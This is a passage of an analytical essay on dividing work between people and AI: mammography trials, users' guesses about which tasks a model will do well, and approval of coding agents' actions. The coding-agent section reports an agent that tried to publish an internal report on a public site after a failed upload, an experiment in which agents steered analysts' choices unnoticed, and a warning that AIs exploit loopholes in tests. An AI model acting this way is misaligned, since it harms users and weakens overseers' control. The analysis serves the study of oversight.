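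The AI still ranked the breasts by risk as well as before, so the problem was mainly the threshold. After about two weeks the researchers raised it, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. To do this, they only needed to see that the AI's behaviour had changed, not to understand how it produced its scores. Part of the change probably came from newer mammography machines. In the team's older data, the same AI recalled 6.3% of women scanned on one model of machine and 10.9% of those scanned on its successor. In one Scottish region, just upgrading the machines' software roughly tripled the recall rate of an AI that had not itself changed.

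MASAI used one type of machine, so it didn't test the division against such a shift. If scores drifted upwards, two radiologists would read more scans, which would waste time but be safe. If scores drifted downwards, some cancers would lose their second reader, and the remaining reader would see a falsely reassuring score. Women with those cancers would still be better protected than if an AI cleared scans alone.

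### Misleading cues and untested patients

A model can also be accurate for a bad reason. In a well-known case, a neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. In the records, they did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Using the model's predictions to decide who could go home would have put these patients in danger. London replies that the model correctly predicted deaths under existing care, and that the mistake would be using it for a different decision. That is right, but someone has to notice that the decision is different, which is easier if they can see what the model relies on.

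The mismatch is less likely in MASAI, where the AI did the same job in the trial as it would do afterwards. A randomised trial would also expose a cue that failed in Sweden, but not one that worked on the trial's machines and failed on others. The marks offer some protection, since a radiologist can see when the software has marked something irrelevant. But scans scored 1 to 7 have no marks, so if a cue wrongly lowered a score into that range, the radiologist would have no mark to check.

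The trial was also limited in its patients and staff. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain (2026) that it took place in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists, and collected no data on race or ethnicity. We therefore can't tell from MASAI whether the score works equally well for every racial or ethnic group. Derek Nguyen of Duke University told Healthcare in Europe that the American regulator does not require validation on diverse data.

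Kelly and colleagues did look at such groups, in scans from 115,973 British women, and found no systematic disparities. But even in a study of that size, the group of mixed ethnicity included only 21 women with cancer. They estimate that a reliable comparison needs 150 to 200 cancers found at screening in each group. Knowing the AI's reasons might suggest which groups to worry about, but researchers would still need to compare its results across enough cancers in each group.

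### What explanation adds to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers normally build one by checking the system against a specification. Jia, McDermid and colleagues observe in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) that a learned model has no clear specification to check it against. Their example is software that advises when to take a patient off a ventilator. Explanations can provide evidence that the model relies on clinically sensible factors and that its output is robust, and they can help developers find faults. Jia and colleagues consider good performance necessary, but they think neither performance nor explanation can assure safety by itself.

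In the British data, Google's AI flagged 25% of the women who later developed an interval cancer. When Kelly and colleagues checked the areas it had marked as suspicious, it had picked the correct breast in 88% of the flagged cases and the precise lesion in 58%. The 25% figure counts a warning about the wrong breast as a success, even though a radiologist following it up would have examined healthy tissue.

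Evidence of this kind would have been most useful before MASAI began, when deciding whether the trial was safe to run. It can't change the trial's result now. If the AI had relied on something odd and women had still done at least as well, the concern would be that screening might go worse at other hospitals or with later versions of the software.

The need to understand the model is pressing for later versions, because trials are slow. The women in MASAI had their scans in 2021 and 2022, and the final results came out in 2026, after the maker had released a successor to the software. A hospital that installs the new version has no trial of it, so it must rely on tests on old scans and whatever the developer can show about how the model works. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes a framework in which British hospitals include evidence from explanations in both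 the safety case and later monitoring, but the paper does not test it.

### What to monitor after adoption

Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran the trial's version of Transpara and its successor on 117,709 Norwegian scans. The new version was better overall. It gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. But it made no progress on interval cancers, and individual cases moved in both directions:

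| Change with the new version | Cancers found at screening (737) | Interval cancers (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Rose to a score of 10 | 58 | 23 |
| Fell from 10 to a lower score | 11 | 24 |

Under the MASAI rule, the 35 women in the bottom row would have lost their second reader because of an update that improved the average. A programme should therefore test each new version on scans with known outcomes before using it. Lång and colleagues stored the trial's mammograms for this purpose. The programme also has to watch current results, because old scans can't show the effect of a new machine.

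| What to track | When the figures arrive | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scans with each score | Within days | A loss of accuracy that leaves these shares unchanged |
| Recall rate | Within weeks | Whether radiologists are recalling the right women |
| Cancers found at each score | Within months | Cancers that nobody found |
| Interval cancers at each score | After about two years | Moderate changes, because the numbers are small |

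Direct signals of drift are slow to arrive. Kelly and colleagues used the recall rate, which is quicker but indirect, because they couldn't wait for diagnoses, and found that it varied so much from week to week that drift was hard to see. Interval cancers are the best measure, but a programme that screens 20,000 women a year would expect only about 31 of them at the trial's rate. Chance alone could produce anything from about 20 to 42, so a 30% rise wouldn't stand out in one year's figures.

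Checking a random sample of the easy cases works badly here, although it would expose the unnoticed decline in the earlier worked example. Radiologists found one cancer in about 5,000 scans scored from 1 to 7, so a second reading of 1,000 of them would usually find nothing. Programmes could learn more by pooling their data, or by re-examining the earlier scan of every woman who develops an interval cancer and recording the scan's score.

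The radiologists need monitoring as well. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of the AI's safety could lead people to rely on it too much over time. The trial offered some protection against this. Before each session, the radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read, so radiologists spent about half their sessions reading without AI. Once a programme uses the AI for everyone, radiologists lose that practice. Keeping some sessions without AI would preserve their skill and allow continued comparison of readings with and without AI, but it would give up part of the savings.

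The programme also has to be able to act on what its monitoring finds. If the score has stopped working, the obvious response is to return to two readers for every scan. Judging by the trial, that would take 80% more readings than screening with AI support, so the programme needs to arrange the extra capacity before it starts using the score.

### Other divisions of the same job

Other trials have given AI different roles in screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares three of them:

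| Trial | Division of work | Cancers found, relative to usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | AI chooses one or two readers and marks suspicious areas | 1.29 (95% interval 1.09–1.51) |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | AI replaces one of two radiologists | 1.04 (1.00–1.09) |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | AI reads alone | 0.98 (0.93–1.04) |
| AI-STREAM, Korea | One radiologist with the AI's marks | 1.14 |

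The review calculates a combined ratio of 1.13 for the three trials but advises against using it, because the trials addressed different questions. The result for AI reading alone also needs care, because no woman in ScreenTrustCAD depended on the AI alone. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists read every scan in the trial without seeing the AI's results, and any scan above a set risk score also went to a meeting.

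Results from routine use are encouraging but less certain. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after Denmark introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens, false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and radiologists had a third less to read. These figures compare the periods before and after AI was introduced, so changes in equipment, staff or patients could explain some of the improvement.

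AI has sometimes done worse when given more authority. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* tested an AI as the sole decision-maker on old scans from three types of machine. Setting a separate threshold for each type cut the number of scans the AI flagged by nearly a third. Even then, the AI was less accurate than two radiologists with a meeting for difficult cases, and it would have sent at least twice as many scans to that meeting.

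## How people guess which tasks a language model will do well

The researchers in the Swedish trial could measure how their AI performed because it did only one task. A general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, may write a client email, check a contract and plan a trip within an hour, and nobody has measured its error rate on most of these tasks. The user therefore decides which tasks to give it, usually by extrapolating from a few answers they have already seen. If the model solved a physics problem, for example, they assume it can do some algebra.

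A language model's performance can vary widely even between tasks on the same subject. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found this for prediction tasks built from a single dataset, and concluded that each task needs its own check.

### Measuring the guesses

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, called this extrapolation the human generalization function. To measure it, they asked each participant to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed the participant how a model had answered a different question and recorded any change in the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, covering subjects from law to logical reasoning.

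In a pilot, most randomly chosen pairs of questions had no effect on people's estimates: seeing the answer to one question did not change how well they expected the other to be answered. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, is no reason to expect good arithmetic. The researchers therefore collected the data in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and they used mostly those pairs in the next stage. This gave them 18,480 examples.

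They then tested BERT on 492 further pairs, which brought the total to 18,972. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that hadn't, it ranked them correctly 81% of the time. A simpler method, based only on whether the model's answer was right, did so 60% of the time. People's guesses therefore follow a pattern that software can learn. BERT also predicted that a wrong answer would change people's minds more often than a right one.

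### Why a better model can do worse

A benchmark, or standard test, gives every model the same questions. In ordinary use, people choose the questions, so a model's accuracy is

Σ *h*(*x*) *t*(*x*)

where *h*(*x*) is the share of the model's work that consists of question *x*, and *t*(*x*) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. A better model has more 1s. But people choose *h* partly from what they have seen the model do, and an impressive answer can lead them to choose badly.

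Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model A can do nothing else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. A user who has seen A's limits gives it only arithmetic. A user who sees B solve a multivariable problem assumes it can do the easier single-variable kind too, and gives it all three types of problem.

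Suppose there are ten questions of each kind, a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer costs *k*.

| | Right | Wrong | Value if *k* = 0.5 | Value if *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, given arithmetic only | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Model B, given all three | 20 | 10 | 15 | −30 |

B is worth 20 − 10*k*, so it becomes the worse choice once an error subtracts more than a right answer adds. B can do everything A can, so the loss comes entirely from how the user divided the work.

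A careful user would hand over a question only if the expected gain is positive. If a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as a right answer does good, and the model has probability *p* of being right, this requires *p* − (1 − *p*)*k* > 0, or *p* > *k* / (1 + *k*). When *k* is 99, the user should be more than 99% sure that the model will be right.

Vafa and colleagues compared eight real models at several of these thresholds, using BERT to estimate what people would believe. A model scored well if people expected its right answers and doubted its wrong ones. Wrong answers counted for more at higher thresholds.

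| Model | Score at a 50% threshold | Score at a 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 (best of eight) | 0.379 (worst of eight) |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 (worst of eight) | 0.392 (best of eight) |

The order reversed, but the margins in the last column are very small. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong. GPT-4's score means that people would have given it about a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly, compared with 61% for Alpaca. The score also ignores how many questions a model gets wrong, so a stronger model could still do less harm overall. The evidence is therefore stronger that a reversal can happen than that it is large in practice.

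Llama-2 correctly answered an economics problem about saving and spending, which made people more confident that it could do a sum, but it got the sum wrong. All eight models tested have long been superseded, and their scores are out of date. Later experiments have looked at whether people still use a model's answer to one question to guess how it will do on another.

### What people expect of a model

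People seem to assume that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested this in *Human Learning about AI* with 414 school maths problems. ChatGPT solved 82% of them and people solved 67%, but a problem's difficulty for people had no relation to whether ChatGPT solved it. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on harder problems, lowering their estimate by about 3 points for every 10 points of extra difficulty, compared with 6.5 for another person. Their expectations rose most after a success on a hard problem and fell most after a failure on an easy one.

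This way of thinking makes it difficult to split a job. In another experiment, 117 people assigned 60 maths problems, one at a time, to a person or an AI, and saw each result. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each kind. The participants then chose whether a person or the AI should do ten more of each kind.

| Division of the 20 problems | Expected number right |
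|---|---|
| People do the easy ones, AI the hard ones | 14.4 |
| AI does everything | 13.2 |
| People do everything | 10.1 |

When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a person, 34% of participants gave it every task. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", only 15% did, and the share who chose the best division rose from 55% to 73%. Giving the AI every task did little harm here, but it would do much more if a mistake on an easy problem had serious consequences.

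People's guesses improve with more experience, but slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 people used one simulated assistant for three tasks. It was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. Participants saw the correct answer after each of the ten rounds in a task, but changed their beliefs only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule. They also carried beliefs from one task to the next, so someone who finished one task 10 points more confident in the assistant began the next 3 or 4 points more confident.

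The paper treats any carry-over of expectations from one task to another as a mistake. That seems too strict, because a system that does well at one task often does well at another. But people may keep assuming this for too long. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) had already found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

Expectations also come from advertising. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each use one of six models after reading a web page that described it accurately, oversold it or undersold it. Before using the model, people rated its intelligence at 5.5 out of 7 if it was oversold and 4.8 if it was undersold. The gap narrowed after three tasks but did not close. The quality of the work depended on which model people used, not on how it was described,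 and that quality did not predict how their ratings changed. Two of the tasks were writing a message and inventing funny acronyms. Quality is hard to judge in such tasks, so people might learn faster from work with clear right answers. Even so, a colleague's good impression of a model is weak evidence that it will do a particular job well.

Wrong beliefs about an AI's abilities can lead people to delegate too much or too little. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a worker who thinks the AI succeeds 70% of the time, when the true figure is 65%, delegates more of the work they should do themselves. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar result for "jagged" AI, whose ability varies sharply between tasks. The more jagged the AI is, the further its reliability in use falls below its benchmark score, and the more workers over-delegate. But cautious workers may miss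 a new version's improvements because they never try it on the tasks it can now do.

### How people judge their own work with a model

To divide the work, people also need to know how well they are doing themselves, and participants in the image experiments often did not. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) had 246 people solve 20 law school admission problems with ChatGPT-4o.

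| | Problems out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People without AI, in an earlier study | 9.5 |
| Participants with ChatGPT | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT alone | 13.7 |
| Participants' estimate of their own score with ChatGPT | 16.5 |
| Participants' estimate of ChatGPT's score alone | 17.7 |

Participants solved more problems with ChatGPT's help, but they overestimated how many they had solved by more than three. They overestimated ChatGPT's performance by four problems, so much of their overconfidence in their own work may have been overconfidence in the model. Their confidence in individual answers was only slightly higher when they were right, averaging 82 out of 100, than when they were wrong, averaging 77. People who knew more about the technology judged their own scores slightly less accurately. A second study of 452 people, which paid participants for accurate self-assessment, found the same overall pattern.

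Fluent text may be part of the reason. Koch's review of this research, *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites work by Shaw and Nave in which people accepted AI suggestions with little scrutiny and became more confident even after the AI had made mistakes.

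People can also misjudge what they have learned. Koch reports that in a field experiment with 994 students, those who practised maths with a standard chatbot did 48% better than other students during practice but 17% worse in a later test without it. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), students who practised with unrestricted access to a language model did not notice the later decline. Such students would overestimate how well they could do the work without the model.

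Professionals have misjudged whether AI saves them time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 software developers. The developers expected AI to reduce the time they took by 24% and afterwards thought it had reduced it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

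That slowdown is probably out of date. METR (2026), the research organisation behind the trial, estimated in February that ten of the original developers were now 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. It thinks the real gain is probably larger, because many developers left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

It is less clear whether people have become better at estimating the gain. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, 349 technical workers said that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was asked. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, reported the smallest gains. METR also reviewed seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain. It could examine the public work of two, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

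People make this error on simple tasks too. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people used AI on such tasks more often than other people had predicted they would use it themselves, and found no evidence that using it saved time or effort.

### Teaching users where a model fails

One remedy is to give users the record of errors that they lack. In 2023 Hussein Mozannar and colleagues used software to find groups of questions that a model often got wrong, describe them in words and teach the descriptions to users. This did not make people more accurate when they worked with a language model. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025).

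They first checked that there was something to teach by looking for topics on which a model got at least a third of the questions wrong. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 had five such topics, which accounted for 38% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11%. A lesson about GPT-4o would have been easier to remember but would have missed most of its mistakes. Finding the topics automatically was harder, and the 2023 software often described them inaccurately.

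Stringham and colleagues asked 20 people to predict when the model would fail, before and after teaching, and 18 improved. They tested predictions because the combined accuracy of user and model can hide what the user has learned, since a user may know that the model will fail on a question and still be unable to answer it. On questions about global facts, their accuracy rose from 13% to 87%. But on moral scenarios it fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied the lessons to questions where they didn't fit.

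The evidence is promising but thin. The participants were doctoral students in the field and their friends, they saw the same questions twice, and no comparison group took the test without the lessons. Someone would also have to revise the lessons for every new version of the model, since an update can change where the model makes errors, as it did with the mammography software.

### Making models fail where people expect

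The other remedy is to change the model. Vafa and colleagues propose judging a model partly by how well people can tell where it will succeed. If a model that solves hard calculus problems also solves all the easy ones, users who see it solve a hard problem can safely expect it to solve easy ones, without being taught how the model behaves. This would help everyone who uses the model, but neither Vafa and colleagues nor Dreyfuss and Raux trained a model to behave this way.

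Dreyfuss and Raux tested how people react to surprising mistakes. They showed 905 current or expecting parents mistakes made by a parenting chatbot. The chatbot gave helpful answers about 95% of the time, according to the podcast Colloquy. The mistaken answers were all equally useless, but some were easier to understand. For instance, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. After seeing understandable mistakes, 49% of parents chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% after seeing strange ones.

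If its errors had been more like a person's, more people would therefore have kept using a good chatbot. But such errors could also do harm, because a parent can see at once that advice on baby food doesn't answer their question, while a sensible-looking mistake may go unnoticed. Making it easier to predict which questions a model will get wrong would be safer than making its wrong answers look reasonable.

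A model could also warn users about the questions it is likely to get wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends this, because people take a plain statement as a confident one. But the warnings would have to be accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. The models were generally overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't.

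An organisation that gives a model the same task many times can use known answers to set a threshold that allows for overconfidence, as with the deferral rule for images. A person with a single unusual request has no such answers to use.

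## Coding agents: who approves each action

A user can read a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but a coding agent acts while it works. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, edits the files of a software project, runs commands on the user's computer and connects to other machines. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts about ten actions for each instruction from the user, and some instructions set off more than 100. A few kinds of action, such as deleting a database, can do harm before the user has any result to check. So users have to decide who approves the agent's actions, as well as which tasks to give it.

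### From the user to an automated check

Originally, Claude Code proposed each command or file change and waited for the user to approve it, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) acknowledges that this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Auto mode is an alternative in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. The second model lets safe actions go ahead. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the job or asks the user.

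Auto mode became the default for many users on 14 August 2026, as Hall reported in *PSA* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the change applied to new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. Auto mode stayed optional at first for large companies on the Enterprise plan. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, on the same Pro, Max and Team plans.

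Users can still choose a different division of work. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the product's documentation, lists several:

| Mode | What the agent does without asking the user | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads project files | Sensitive work, unfamiliar code |
| Accept edits | Also edits files and runs common file commands | Code the user is reviewing |
| Plan | Reads files, and runs commands that the automated check approves | Exploring a project before changing it |
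| Auto | Everything, subject to the automated check | Long tasks |

The advice to use manual mode for unfamiliar code is reasonable, because surprises are more likely there. But a user who doesn't know the code will also find it hard to judge whether a command will damage it.

### The evidence for changing the default

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many were clicking without reading. The approval rate alone isn't enough to conclude that, because if two commands in every thousand are dangerous, a perfect reviewer still approves 99.8% of all commands.

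By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, so people evidently do push back on some requests. Users usually know whether a plan is what they want, but to judge a permission request they have to work out whether a line of technical text will have harmful side effects.

Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ever ran. The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

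The published counts are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the check caught, but only 5% of those it missed. They added almost nothing here, whereas in the image experiments people and the AI made up for each other's errors.

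The testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fitts and colleagues would have expected this of people who monitor something that rarely goes wrong. Some of the drop may have another cause, since testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

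### How far the evidence goes

Anthropic studied its own product, and it benefits when users let the agent run for longer. The testers had less reason than most developers to be careful, because the code wasn't theirs and they had nothing to lose if it was destroyed. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. It is hard to say which effect was larger. Still, developers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the check, so the check is probably better at catching them.

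Ordinary review involves more than spotting planted commands. Unlike a planted command, a real dangerous one arises from the work in progress, and the user may know things that affect the risk, such as whether a database is a disposable copy. Real dangers are also often less obvious. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The command would have been harmless if the document had been public. The check blocked the command and prompted the user to decide what to do.

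The experiment also counted only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. To judge the new division of work, a company also needs to know how often the check stops safe commands. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, the check blocked something in about 10% of sessions, but that figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). This suggests the check doesn't slow developers down much, although developers who were already more productive may have been quicker to adopt auto mode.

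Anthropic examined real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how much harm occurred in each session and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

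These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk of an ordinary session, which is

(share of sessions flagged) × (share of flagged sessions with serious harm)

Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones. Serious harm would then occur in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 automated ones, and manual approval would look slightly safer. The real shares may be very different, but we can't interpret the comparison without knowing them. Users also chose their own mode at the time, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

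Manual approval may not be the fairest comparison. By June 2026, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written standing rules that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. For these users, the check adds a review where there was little or none, which is a strong argument for the new default regardless of how well testers behave.

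The argument is weaker for the October extension. Anthropic says its data are specific to Claude Code, and an agent that handles email or documents takes different actions. Nobody can take back an email that a customer has read, whereas software developers can usually restore an earlier version of a file.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers are using. The experiment is a reason to handle these reviews differently from routine approval requests. A reviewer who knows a change is risky and has set aside time for it has a different task from someone who meets a dangerous command among 50 routine ones, though nobody has measured how much better that reviewer does.

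Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that oversight is poor partly because of how companies design agents. Developers tell users to check what agents do but give them almost none of the tools they would need, and long use of automation then weakens the skills that review requires. On this view, the 13.6% reflects the poor design of the permission requests as much as people's ability to review. A fairer test would ask people to review only the few actions that nobody could undo, with a plain description of what each would change. Anthropic compared its check with the old permission requests, so its results don't show how well people would do under a better design.

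### How experienced users supervise

Many users had moved away from approving each action before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared people with different amounts of experience, counting a "turn" as the time from when Claude starts working until it stops:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude needed no approval for any action | about 20% | over 40% |
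| Turns in which the user interrupted Claude | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in method. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The interruption rate also doesn't show whether users stopped the agent at the right moments.

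Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In the first case, users contributed knowledge about the project, but neither case required them to know how the model works inside.

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, which analyzed about 400,000 sessions, also supports this. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do the work. An AI model rated each user's expertise in the task, which differs from programming skill. For example, an accountant who has never written code can be an expert user if they know exactly which rules an accounting script must follow and notice when it breaks one.

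| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's actions per instruction | 5 | 12 |
| Troubled sessions that still ended in verified success | 4% | 15% |

Most of the benefit came from being competent, and being expert added less. A programming background made only a modest difference. In sessions that produced code, software professionals reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Verified success required firm evidence, such as passing tests.

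In Chen and colleagues' terms, these users had a good grasp of *f*, the correct answer, and could use it to steer and correct the agent. However, the model's ratings of expertise depended partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went well for other reasons may have made its user look more expert, which would exaggerate the link.

### When the agent influences the person's decisions

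People who make most of the planning decisions seem to keep control of what matters. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested whether they do. They asked 50 professional analysts to use Claude Code to estimate how an advisory programme had affected farms in a fictional cooperative, and to recommend whether to expand or end it.

The analysts had to make four choices of method, each between two defensible options. One was whether to measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to costs. For every analyst and every choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, but the analysts didn't know this. The agent was instructed to argue honestly and, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), to change its position if the data clearly contradicted that position.

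The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The four coin flips alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. When the analysts explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

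Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake in any single case. An analyst with no strong view may sensibly accept a colleague's suggestion. But a company that puts an expert in charge of these choices expects the expert's judgement, and here it mostly got arbitrary choices. If the same model advises thousands of analysts, its preferences could also push all their work in one direction.

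The study has weaknesses. The client was fictional, the work took about an hour, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. An agent assigned to favour one side may also argue for it more persistently than agents usually do. But these weaknesses can't easily explain such a large effect. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) presents the effect as a problem for human oversight of AI-assisted work in general.

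It also casts doubt on the 70% figure. The classifier used the session record to credit each decision to Claude or the user, but a decision the user announces may have started as the agent's suggestion.

Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, suggests giving the agent standing instructions to point out such choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Turner also wants analysts to know how their conclusions would change under the alternatives. Four choices with two options each give 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 versions of the analysis, and an agent can run all of them with little effort. If 15 versions support expanding the programme, it hardly matters that the analyst deferred to the agent. If eight do, the analyst knows that the recommendation depends on judgement and can spend time on it. The analyst can learn this without knowing why the agent preferred one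 method.

### Handing over what is easy to check

Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, turn this idea into a general principle. They list eleven characteristics of a task that should affect how someone delegates it. Six are its complexity, uncertainty, duration, cost, constraints and the resources it needs. The other five have the most direct bearing on oversight:

| Characteristic | Less oversight needed | More oversight needed |
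|---|---|---|
| Criticality (how serious a failure would be) | Tidying an internal web page | Changing a payment system |
| Verifiability (how easily someone can check the result) | A mathematical proof | Open-ended research |
| Reversibility (whether someone can undo the effects) | Drafting an email | Sending it |
| Contextuality (how much background, often private, the task needs) | Sorting a public list | Answering a client's complaint |
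| Subjectivity (how far success is a matter of taste) | Fixing a calculation | Designing a logo |

Tomašev and colleagues think a person can delegate work without having to trust whoever does it, which they call "trustless" delegation, when the result is easy to verify. When the result is hard to verify, they think the person delegating needs either a worker they have good reason to trust or expensive supervision.

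Some arithmetic shows why a good check can replace knowledge of the worker. Let *a* be the chance that an agent's work is right, and *m* the share of wrong work that gets past the check. If the check passes all correct work, the chance that accepted work is right is

*a* / [*a* + (1 − *a*) *m*]

| | Check misses 1% of wrong work | Check misses 30% of wrong work |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right 50% of the time | 99.0% | 76.9% |
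| Agent right 90% of the time | 99.9% | 96.8% |

With the strict check, replacing a poor agent with a good one improves the accepted work by less than a percentage point. The poor agent wastes more time, because half its attempts fail, but little bad work gets through. With the loose check, the choice of agent makes a 20-point difference, so the person has to know a lot more about the agent.

Somebody therefore still has to understand the check. Software tests cover only the cases their author thought of. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that an AI may exploit loopholes in the measure of its success instead of doing what its designers wanted. An agent that has learned to satisfy tests without solving the problem will get more wrong work past them than a human programmer would, so *m* has to be based on the errors this agent makes. Users of the automated approver in Claude Code no longer have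 to judge each command, but they too rely on someone having measured what the check misses.

Testing the result also doesn't prevent damage along the way. An agent can write a program that passes every test and delete customer records while doing so. That is why reversibility needs separate attention, and why Tomašev and colleagues want stricter limits on authority for actions that nobody can undo. For a coding project, a sensible division is to let the agent change files freely in a copy of the project, test the result, and require a person's approval only for the few steps that affect live systems.

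This scheme relies less on explanations. Tomašev and colleagues accept that explanations help people build trust in an AI's ability, but doubt that they are reliable enough or practical on a large scale.

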